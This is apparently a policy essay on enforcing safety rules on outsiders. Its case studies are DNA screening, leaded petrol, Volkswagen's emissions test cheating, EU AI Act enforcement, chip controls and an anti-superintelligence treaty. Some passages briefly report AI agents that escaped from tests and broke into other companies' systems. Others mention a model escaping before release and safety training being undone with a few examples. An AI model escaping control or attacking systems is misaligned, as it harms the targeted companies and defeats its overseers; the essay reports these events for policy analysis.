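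Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve the act before it can take effect.

Even a good American law would leave some foreign suppliers uncovered. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, counting companies rather than sales. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could still spread abroad if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to American customers. Ports put similar pressure on foreign ships. Such a requirement should work on a supplier that depends on American sales, but not on one that sells only in its home country.

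### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it stopped engines from knocking. Cars released the lead in their exhaust, and much of it settled in the dust and soil near roads, where children took it in. Lead damages children's brains even in small amounts.

A country that removed lead from its petrol bore most of the cost and got most of the benefit. Changing how refineries made petrol typically added one or two US cents a litre, according to the World Bank in the 1990s. The air in the country's own streets became cleaner, even if neighbouring countries kept using leaded petrol.

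In the United States, new cars had catalytic converters from the mid-1970s. These clean the exhaust but stop working if lead gets into them, so petrol stations had to offer unleaded fuel. Joseph Annest and colleagues measured the effect in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983), using blood samples from a national health survey. Average blood lead fell 37% in four years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the decline in the amount of lead used in petrol.

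James Pirkle and colleagues reported in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (1994) that Americans' average blood lead level fell 78%, from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991. They thought removing lead from petrol was a major cause, but it doesn't explain the whole fall, because manufacturers had also largely stopped using lead solder in food cans. Americans' blood lead fell even though Mexico went on selling leaded petrol until the late 1990s.

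Partial adoption worked less well inside the country. Leaded petrol was cheaper, and while stations sold both kinds, some drivers put it into cars that needed unleaded. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed cars in the early 1980s and found that this had happened to more than a tenth of those that needed unleaded. The lead damaged their catalytic converters, so they also released more of other pollutants. The EPA responded by cutting the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90% between 1985 and 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the European Union largely did so in 2000.

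More than 100 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme joined with governments and companies to begin a campaign against it. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it by 2006. Algeria was the last country to stop, when its petrol stations ran out of leaded petrol in July 2021.

The rule against leaded petrol took a long time to spread, even though its local benefits were clear. Governments had to spend money on refineries straight away, while the benefits to children's health came gradually and never appeared in the refineries' accounts. Some drivers also believed that unleaded petrol would ruin older engines. Innospec, which made the lead additive and was its remaining seller, had a strong interest in delay. In 2010 it admitted that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying the additive.

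The delay in phasing out leaded fuel harmed people in the countries that waited, but the countries that had already acted kept most of the benefit. A campaign could therefore persuade governments one at a time, without promising any of them that the rest would follow. The phase-out is still incomplete because many small piston-engine aircraft use leaded fuel.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

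Volkswagen's diesel cars were already subject to legal limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The cars met the limits in the official laboratory test but exceeded them on the road. In the test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on, but reduced them in ordinary driving.

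Fully controlling exhaust emissions had drawbacks that Volkswagen wanted to avoid. Depending on the model, it could use more fuel, wear out parts sooner or require drivers to refill a cleaning fluid more often. The people who breathed the exhaust would have benefited. Drivers couldn't see or smell the difference, so customers couldn't tell which cars fully controlled their emissions and choose those.

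The weakness in the test was much older than Volkswagen's software. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the American government over about 1.3 million diesel engines that were clean in the laboratory but much dirtier on the motorway. Regulators then paid more attention to trucks' emissions on the road, and researchers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment to measure them. Carmakers could still get cars approved through laboratory tests.

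In 2013 the university's researchers put such equipment in three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet the standard in ordinary use.

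California's regulator and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California found that the updated cars still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

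The penalties varied greatly. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion, or roughly $30,000 for each car covered, mainly to buy back or repair cars with the smaller diesel engine. In 2017 it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018 in a case about 10.7 million cars, or about €93 a car. Volkswagen had other costs in Europe, including recalls and compensation, but a company deciding whether to cheat would find the American figure far more worrying.

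Before the scandal, European regulators knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests, and they were developing a road test. The scandal gave them the political support to finish it. New models have had to pass the road test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. At first, the test allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, so a car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later tightened this to 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. In the United States, the EPA told carmakers in 2015 that it would add tests without describing them in advance, which makes it much harder to write software that recognises a test.

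### What kept each gap open

| | Who pays to comply? | Who benefits? | Can users switch to a supplier without the rule? | Can outsiders measure a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-address validation | The network operator | Mostly people on other networks | Yes | Partly, and most reliably from inside the network |
| DNA screening | The supplier, and customers whose orders it delays | Everyone an outbreak could reach | Yes | Yes, with authorised test orders |
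| Unleaded petrol | Refineries and drivers | Mostly people in the same country | Only while leaded petrol is on sale nearby | Yes, from samples of fuel or blood |
| Car emissions | The carmaker and its customers | People who breathe the exhaust | Not legally, as all new cars need approval | Yes, with portable equipment on the road |

In all four cases, the company that must comply pays for benefits that go mostly to other people. With petrol and cars, many of those people live in the country that makes the rule, so their own government has a reason to impose it. An American law on internet filtering would mainly protect people on other networks, many of them abroad, and Americans would still receive forged traffic from other countries. A DNA law protects the country that passes it more directly, but an outbreak could still begin with DNA ordered from a supplier the law does not cover.

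Good measurement doesn't close a gap if nothing happens to those who fail. CAIDA has published the names of failing networks for years, and many still don't filter. In the Volkswagen case, the law carried heavy penalties, but the official test didn't measure emissions on the road. Once tests of three cars with portable equipment showed the difference, regulators had the power to act. Measurement also helped against illegal CFC-11 because China already had a law against producing it.

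DNA suppliers have asked for binding rules, whereas internet companies have resisted them, although both have to pay for other people's safety. Competition probably explains the difference. A DNA supplier can lose an order to a rival that doesn't screen, so it benefits from a law that makes the rival screen too. Hardly any customers choose an internet provider because it doesn't filter forged packets, so a provider that filters would gain little from forcing others to do the same. Forged traffic is also a less urgent problem for victims who can afford protection against a flood of it, whereas nobody can buy comparable protection against an engineered outbreak.

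How long a gap lasts is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters. Leaded petrol took almost half a century to disappear worldwide, but every country that stopped using it early benefited. A DNA rule could cover nearly the whole market within a few years and still fail if a dangerous customer found one of the suppliers outside it.

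## Where can an AI rule be enforced if the developer refuses it?

An authority can sometimes impose a safety rule on an AI developer that refuses it, because the developer needs customers, app stores or websites to reach them, large numbers of chips, and a home government that lets it operate. Each is a possible enforcement point, much like a port that turns away unsafe ships whatever flag they fly. Enforcement at some of these points can make a developer safer, but at others it can only slow the developer down.

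### Selling in the European Union

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the AI Act still binds it and every other company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Open-weight developers are excused from some of the paperwork unless their model is in the advanced group.

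The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce developers' duties under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Before then, it could only talk to developers about them. It still prefers to start with informal talks, but if those fail, it has stronger options, which the Commission lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

1. It can demand documents and information.
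2. It can demand access to a model and test it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do this if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent experts.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk.
4. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
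5. It can tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, even if it earned only a small part of its turnover in Europe. This ceiling of 3% is lower than those in the EU's laws on online platforms (6%) and data protection (4%). But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the Commission fines AI developers directly, which avoids the delays and inconsistency of relying on 27 national data protection authorities.

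The power to withdraw a model is the Act's closest equivalent to a port's power to ban a ship, and it works best on developers with a lot of European business. Suppose that complying with the Act costs a developer €8 million a year. If the developer makes a profit of €500 million a year in Europe, it will comply, and it may well use the same safeguards everywhere to avoid running two versions. If it makes only €5 million, it is better off leaving. Europeans then lose the product, and the developer carries on unchanged elsewhere.

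### The Commission's first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month by requesting information from AI companies. It probably sent the requests on 24 August, with the news coming out two days later. The 24 August date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies and dealt with the requests himself. The legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August.

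The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, but the Commission did not publish their names. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the spokesman's total better.

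Virkkunen confirmed in an October interview that Chinese companies were among the recipients, and also named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Neither report names the Chinese companies, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai had to answer.

The safety questions covered what protections the companies had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had replied by 9 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. If that includes the Chinese companies, the EU has obtained at least some information from developers that never signed the Code. Fines for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers probably helped.

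On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already described the earlier requests as an investigation, which seems premature because in November Virkkunen still said the Commission could open investigations later.

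OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so the most pointed questions so far have gone to developers that adopted it. That is understandable, because their incidents are the best known, but it does not show how the Commission would deal with a developer that refused to cooperate.

### What European enforcement misses

The Act may not cover a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only once a model is on the market, which would leave out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court may have to decide who is right. The answer matters for loss of control because a model can escape before its developer releases it.

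The AI Office is also small. In 2026 it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Even if those 40 only supervised the ten or so companies with the most advanced models, each company would have about four supervisors. The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that penalties could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it under the platform law two years later.

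Someone who removes a model's safeguards may take on no duties under the Act's rules for model providers. Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that a person who alters a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission judges largely by how much computing the change took. But researchers have undone a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The original developer keeps its duties, but the person who made the model dangerous used too little computing to count as a provider.

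The Commission also has little to withhold from a developer that earns nothing in Europe. If DeepSeek stopped serving European customers, people there could still download its existing models.

### Refusing to buy

A government can put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy its products. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), from the newsletter China Tech Bite, describes two American proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, out of the Department of Defense. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, so a supplier couldn't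 avoid the ban by renaming a model or training it a little further.

These bills could influence companies well beyond the government. An American software firm that wants federal contracts might drop Alibaba's Qwen from all its products, because maintaining a separate version for the government is expensive.

But the bills apply according to who made a model, regardless of its safeguards. If Alibaba published an excellent safety framework and let American inspectors examine its models, it would still be on the Senate's list, so the prospect of these contracts gives it no reason to do either. The ozone treaty handled this better by letting members trade with a non-member that followed its limits.

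### App stores and search engines

On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. The ban was the ninth in the AI Act, and the first eight had applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

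The ban that EU lawmakers agreed in May covers systems that a company sells to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator with poor safeguards could therefore break the law. Part of the political pressure for the ban arose because Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced such images early in the year.

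The maker of a nudification app may be a tiny company abroad that ignores the European Commission. On the day the EU ban on these apps took effect, the Commission instead sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta AI). The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether these services had assessed the risks, how they stopped such apps from spreading and what they did to keep users, including children, from downloading them. App stores are often the main way people get these apps, and search engines are another, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026).

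The Commission did this under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large platforms responsible for reducing the risks of what they carry. Apple and Google have far more to lose in Europe than the maker of a nudification app. They can also remove the app from their stores in every member state without identifying its maker or getting the maker's agreement.

The Commission said the requests don't mean that the platforms have broken the law, according to Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*. It had already asked both app stores about nudification apps in October 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Az Európai Bizottság vizsgálja a kiskorúak védelmére vonatkozó szabályok betartását* (2025), and it was still asking more than a year later. The new ban should make it harder for a store to argue that it may carry these apps.

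People can still find the same tools on websites or run an image model on their own computers. But the total harm is the sum of individual cases, so the measure is worth having even if half of the people who lose an app find another tool.

Enforcing the rule through app stores would do much less against skilled hackers, who don't get their models there. For open-weight models, the closest equivalent to an app store is a site such as Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Removing a dangerous model from the site would put off casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could post it somewhere else.

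### Chips and rented computers

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, including many made abroad with American technology. The US government has changed the limits several times since.

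Chips are much easier to stop at a border than models, but people still smuggle chips. Gomes cites a December 2025 case in which the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, which is enough to be useful to a developer but far fewer than the leading companies use.

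Renting is a bigger loophole, because a Chinese company can use chips that never enter China. It can pay a data centre in another Asian country and train its models there over the internet. The US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules on this. Tom's Hardware relays two reports from November 2026 that data centres in the region had spare capacity and that Z.ai had allegedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The spare capacity is good evidence that the rules took away computing power that Chinese companies would have used. The delay is weaker evidence, since developers postpone models for many reasons.

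Chinese developers can switch to domestic chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do with Huawei's, but these are still much worse. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do up to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, has twice the memory, and moves data to and from that memory about five times as fast. Huawei could partly make up for this by supplying more chips, if it could manufacture enough of them.

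American developers also control the output of their models, which their Chinese rivals want to use to train their own. In October Anthropic described new defences against this practice, called distillation. By the company's own figures, the defences had cut the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also warned that distillation would move to other American companies' models if those companies didn't introduce similar defences.

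All of these measures slow a developer down without making it adopt a safety rule. If the rental rules delayed Z.ai's next model by three months, hospitals would have three more months to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. But the model would still have only the safeguards Z.ai chose to give it. The chip rules don't require Z.ai to publish a safety framework, train its models to refuse harmful requests or keep their weights private.

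The United States could enforce a safety rule by offering chips on the condition that developers follow it. For example, it could license a Chinese developer to rent 20,000 chips as long as outside experts tested its models before release. The developer would then have a reason to follow the rule, because breaking it would mean losing access to the chips. Such a deal would be hard to agree on, because American policy aims to keep China behind as well as to prevent accidents, and the Chinese government would distrust the outside experts. The offer would also lose its value as Huawei's chips improved.

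Gomes doubts that restrictions do much for safety. DeepSeek developed its R1 model under severe limits on hardware and published the weights in January 2025. Gomes argues that when people lose access to the services that authorities can see, they turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and models on private machines. He would rather allow wide access to models and put the controls into the chips. For instance, a chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of the training it had done, or limit how much work it would do for a user who hid that record. An authority could then enforce a rule long after the chip had left the factory. But these controls would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and a government could misuse them to watch ordinary users.

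### The developer's own government

A developer's own government has more power over it than any foreign regulator, because it can reach the developer's staff, offices and bank accounts. Khawam (2026) recounts an example in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. It could do this only because the models ran on servers it controlled.

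China's government has also started to use export rules. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country, so if the final rule treats publication as an export, a Chinese developer could not openly release a model with the banned abilities.

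Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the models with reduced hacking skills, came out within weeks of this proposal. Alibaba, which withheld the weights of its new flagship, had also reduced its latest models' offensive abilities, according to Ding and Anderson.

The draft ban may have contributed to this, but the timing is weak evidence that it was the main cause. Developers plan and train large models over months, so a proposal from October could have affected only the last stages of a model released in early November. Z.ai had also taken precautions before the draft existed, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

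The developers also had other reasons. China's government had been signalling its concern about AI risks, so the developers may have expected the rule. CrowdStrike's report on hackers using a DeepSeek model was bad publicity for Chinese AI. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities would become strong enough to do real harm. Alibaba had a commercial reason too, since it can charge for access to a model that nobody can download.

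Some of the weakness may not be deliberate. Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models fall short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity, and links their slower progress to the chip shortage. A developer that can't match its American rivals at hacking might claim it was being cautious. Independent tests that include a serious attempt to restore the missing skills through further training would help distinguish the two explanations.

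Even if China adopts the export ban in full, the ban would protect foreign hospitals and governments from tools sold abroad but let people inside China go on using them. CrowdStrike linked the hackers in its report to China, so the ban might not affect them. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. If that is the main reason for the ban, Beijing could relax it for friendly countries or keep the strongest models for its own agencies.

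China is also preparing domestic rules. In early November its main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. These could do more for safety than the export ban, because they would apply to a model before anyone used it, in China or abroad.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

If a developer's own government has the most power over it, other states can try to pressure that government. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues set out a way to do this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).

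1. States create an international AI organisation, which sets minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. The organisation inspects how each state regulates its developers and certifies the states that meet the standards. It does not certify companies.
3. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI from an uncertified state or relied on it somewhere in their supply chain.
4. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified states.

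Civil aviation is the model for this. A UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines. The United States conducts its own assessments against the agency's standards and restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail. A careful airline can therefore lose business because its government supervises airlines poorly, which gives it a reason to press for better supervision.

For AI, one advantage of the proposal is that the organisation only has to inspect governments, while each government deals with its own developers. The proposal also rewards states for what they do, so a state that lost access could regain it by improving its rules. The import ban would be weak with a handful of members and become strong if many joined, as in Barrett's account of the ozone treaty.

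Checking the imports would be difficult. If an engineer designs a washing machine with help from an uncertified model, the machine looks exactly like one the engineer designed alone. For the same reason, the ozone treaty's members gave up on banning circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. A customs officer could more easily check software that sends requests to a model abroad, because the requests leave a trace. The ban would probably work for online services and products with a model built in, and much less well for everything else.

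The largest AI powers would also be very hard to exclude. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. A group of states that banned American AI would cut itself off from most of the best models. The group could threaten to exclude a smaller country much more credibly. The scheme therefore needs the United States, and preferably China, among its founders.

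Certification can also fail within a certified state. The state could miss a careless developer, much as China missed the workshops using CFC-11. The proposal leaves out military AI, so a state could meet every standard for its companies while its army built a dangerous system.

### A draft treaty with measures against non-parties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Their draft agreement would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of somewhat smaller training runs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's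 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

Under the draft, members would not sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could also act to stop it. They would normally start with sanctions and other peaceful measures, but could go on to sabotage or, as a last resort, military attacks on the data centres.

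Such threats make more sense for superintelligence than for most AI harms. If a single project could endanger everyone, a treaty that lets one state continue may achieve little. Import bans would be a weak response, because a state that expected a decisive advantage would accept the loss of trade.

Military threats are dangerous in themselves, and a member of the agreement might attack because of mistaken intelligence. They are also credible only against fairly weak states. Nobody could safely bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, and both of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, have them. Scher and colleagues therefore build their agreement around a coalition led by those two countries, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. If both countries agreed, controlling the chips might be enough to stop most others, but without their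 agreement the measures against non-parties would not be enough.

### How AI compares with ships and CFCs

Five conditions helped states enforce shipping and ozone rules on outsiders. AI meets some of them, and which ones it meets depends on whether an authority is trying to control a model's training, a service that runs on the developer's servers, or weights that anyone can download.

| Condition | Training a large model | A model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
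|---|---|---|---|
| Visible breaches | Partly: a big data centre is easy to see, but the work inside it is not | Partly: outsiders can test the model, but the developer can change it later | Yes at release, but private changes and use are hidden |
| Passage through members' territory | Yes, if the chips come from a member | Yes, if it has customers there | No |
| Costly exclusion | Yes, while the best chips have no good substitute | Yes, for developers with many customers there | Rarely, since the download is free |
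| Affordable substitutes | Hard to judge, because a limit on training gives up new abilities | Often, since the developer can add safeguards to the same product | Partly: the developer can remove dangerous skills or host the model |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, about ten for the most advanced models | Few developers, but a very large number of people with copies |

Hosted services are the most like cargo ships, because the authority in a market the developer wants to reach can test the service and shut it out. The AI Act therefore has a fair chance of working on a company like Meta, even though Meta refused the Code. The main difference is that a port inspector can recognize a sound fire door, while experts still disagree about how to show that an advanced model is safe.

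Chips are more like CFCs because a few large producers make them and they are physical goods that have to cross borders. Controls on chips could also weaken in a similar way. CFC-11 eventually became cheap enough for small illegal producers to make, and in ten years many more companies may be able to afford the computing power that only a few can afford today.

An authority can require tests or forbid the release before a developer publishes a model's weights, but it can't recall them afterwards, because the files can be copied across borders without any check. Once the weights are public, the best place to enforce a rule is the hardware needed to run the model. Beam, an open-weight model that the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary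 computer has. Compressed the same way, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B would need only about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer, but it scores 20 on a widely used index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Many people who want to misuse the strongest open-weight models therefore have to rent servers, and a law could require server rental companies to check their customers and cut off those who carry out attacks. Such a law would not reach anyone who could make do with a smaller model, and small models keep getting better. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, partly because smaller models caught up with it. The law also would not reach a hacking group with its own servers and its government's protection, which could keep using its copy indefinitely.

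## Is a safety rule worth adopting if others never will?

No law can take an open-weight model away from a hacking group that runs its own copy under its government's protection. A developer that knows this may doubt that making its own models safer does any good. Philosophers have studied the same doubt in older cases, such as those of scientists who work on weapons and governments that sell them. This doubt is sometimes a good reason to drop a precaution, but less often than people who appeal to it tend to think.

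### "If I don't, someone else will"

The replaceability argument tries to show that a company has no reason to avoid doing something harmful if another company would do it instead. For AI, it goes like this:

1. If this company doesn't build the unsafe system, another company will.
2. The harm will then happen anyway.
3. Holding back would therefore prevent nothing, and it would cost the company money and influence.
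4. So the company may as well build the system.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but takes a job doing it because someone else would if he refused. Glover finds the argument very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. He also points out that it would excuse a great deal, even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the job.

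### How complete is the replacement?

The first two premises are factual claims that are often only partly true. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a person's impact by subtracting what their replacement would have done. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor's choice of job saves one extra life a week, and harm can be measured the same way.

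Suppose a company's unsafe model would lead to 100 serious attacks a year. If the company withholds it, there is a 90% chance that a rival releases a weaker model in its place four months later, which leads to 80 attacks a year. The expected number of attacks in the first year is then 0.9 × 80 × 8/12, or 48, so withholding the model prevents 52. After that it prevents 28 a year. The company's restraint prevents more than half of the harm in the first year, even though a rival will probably release a substitute.

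A company prevents less harm by withholding its model if a rival will release one anyway. The company then needs to consider only its model's marginal risk, which is the risk it would add to that of the rival's model.

Politicians often use the replaceability argument to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, replies that the existence of other sellers proves little unless we also know how much they would sell, when and at what price, because an extra seller can lower prices and let the buyer afford more. Buyers also usually choose a supplier for a reason, such as quality or price, so a seller should start by assuming that its sale makes a difference. An AI developer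 whose customers picked its model for being better or cheaper should likewise hesitate to call itself replaceable.

In a more ambitious version of the argument, the replacement would be worse. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines British politicians' claim that arming Saudi Arabia put Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm the Saudis did in war. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains a similar argument against pausing alone, that less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

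Even if Anthropic is right, its argument justifies staying in the race but not dropping every precaution. Most safeguards are too small a burden to decide who wins. From May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it found it could do so at a reasonable cost, whatever its rivals were doing. The argument applies only to rules burdensome enough to push the adopter out of the lead, such as a long pause.

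### When each share of the harm is tiny

Some developers would say that their model makes too small a difference to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 hungry bandits who raid a village. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits feel guilty, so on the second raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

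Glover's solution is to hold a person who contributes a hundredth of a harm responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could notice it alone. This works well for harms that add up. If a developer's model adds two cyberattacks a year to a hundred others, the developer is responsible for those two, however many attacks other developers' models add.

Glover treats elections differently, because a candidate who is going to lose by 1,000 votes gains nothing from one more. Harms that depend on a threshold can work the same way. If coverage has to pass 80% before a malicious instruction stops spreading between AI agents, and it is certain to stay at 30%, one more small adopter won't stop the outbreak. That adopter can still protect its own customers, and developers are rarely that certain about what the others will do.

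### Side effects and spirals

Glover thinks side effects usually defeat the replaceability argument. The scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, while the other applicants may not care how useful their work is. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. He can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.

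Glover says the side effects people most often underrate are spirals, in which each person's choice influences the next. When people sell a falling currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Something similar may happen with safety promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how people reacted after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and one question was why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. It is too early to tell whether other companies have weakened their policies for this reason.

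Other philosophers deny that only the outcome matters. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the Soviet dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. On this view, a company should refuse to build a dangerous system even if a rival will certainly build the same one. Glover disagrees, because he thinks someone who refuses when refusing makes things worse is putting his own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

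But replaceability does not seem to excuse everything. Christensen cites the philosopher Victor Tadros's example of a soldier who is about to kill a villager and offers a passing traveller some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager will die either way, but it would surely still be wrong to kill him for jellybeans. Christensen notes that most arms sellers, unlike this traveller, don't intend the harm. The same is true of AI developers, so the example shows only that replaceability is not always a complete excuse.

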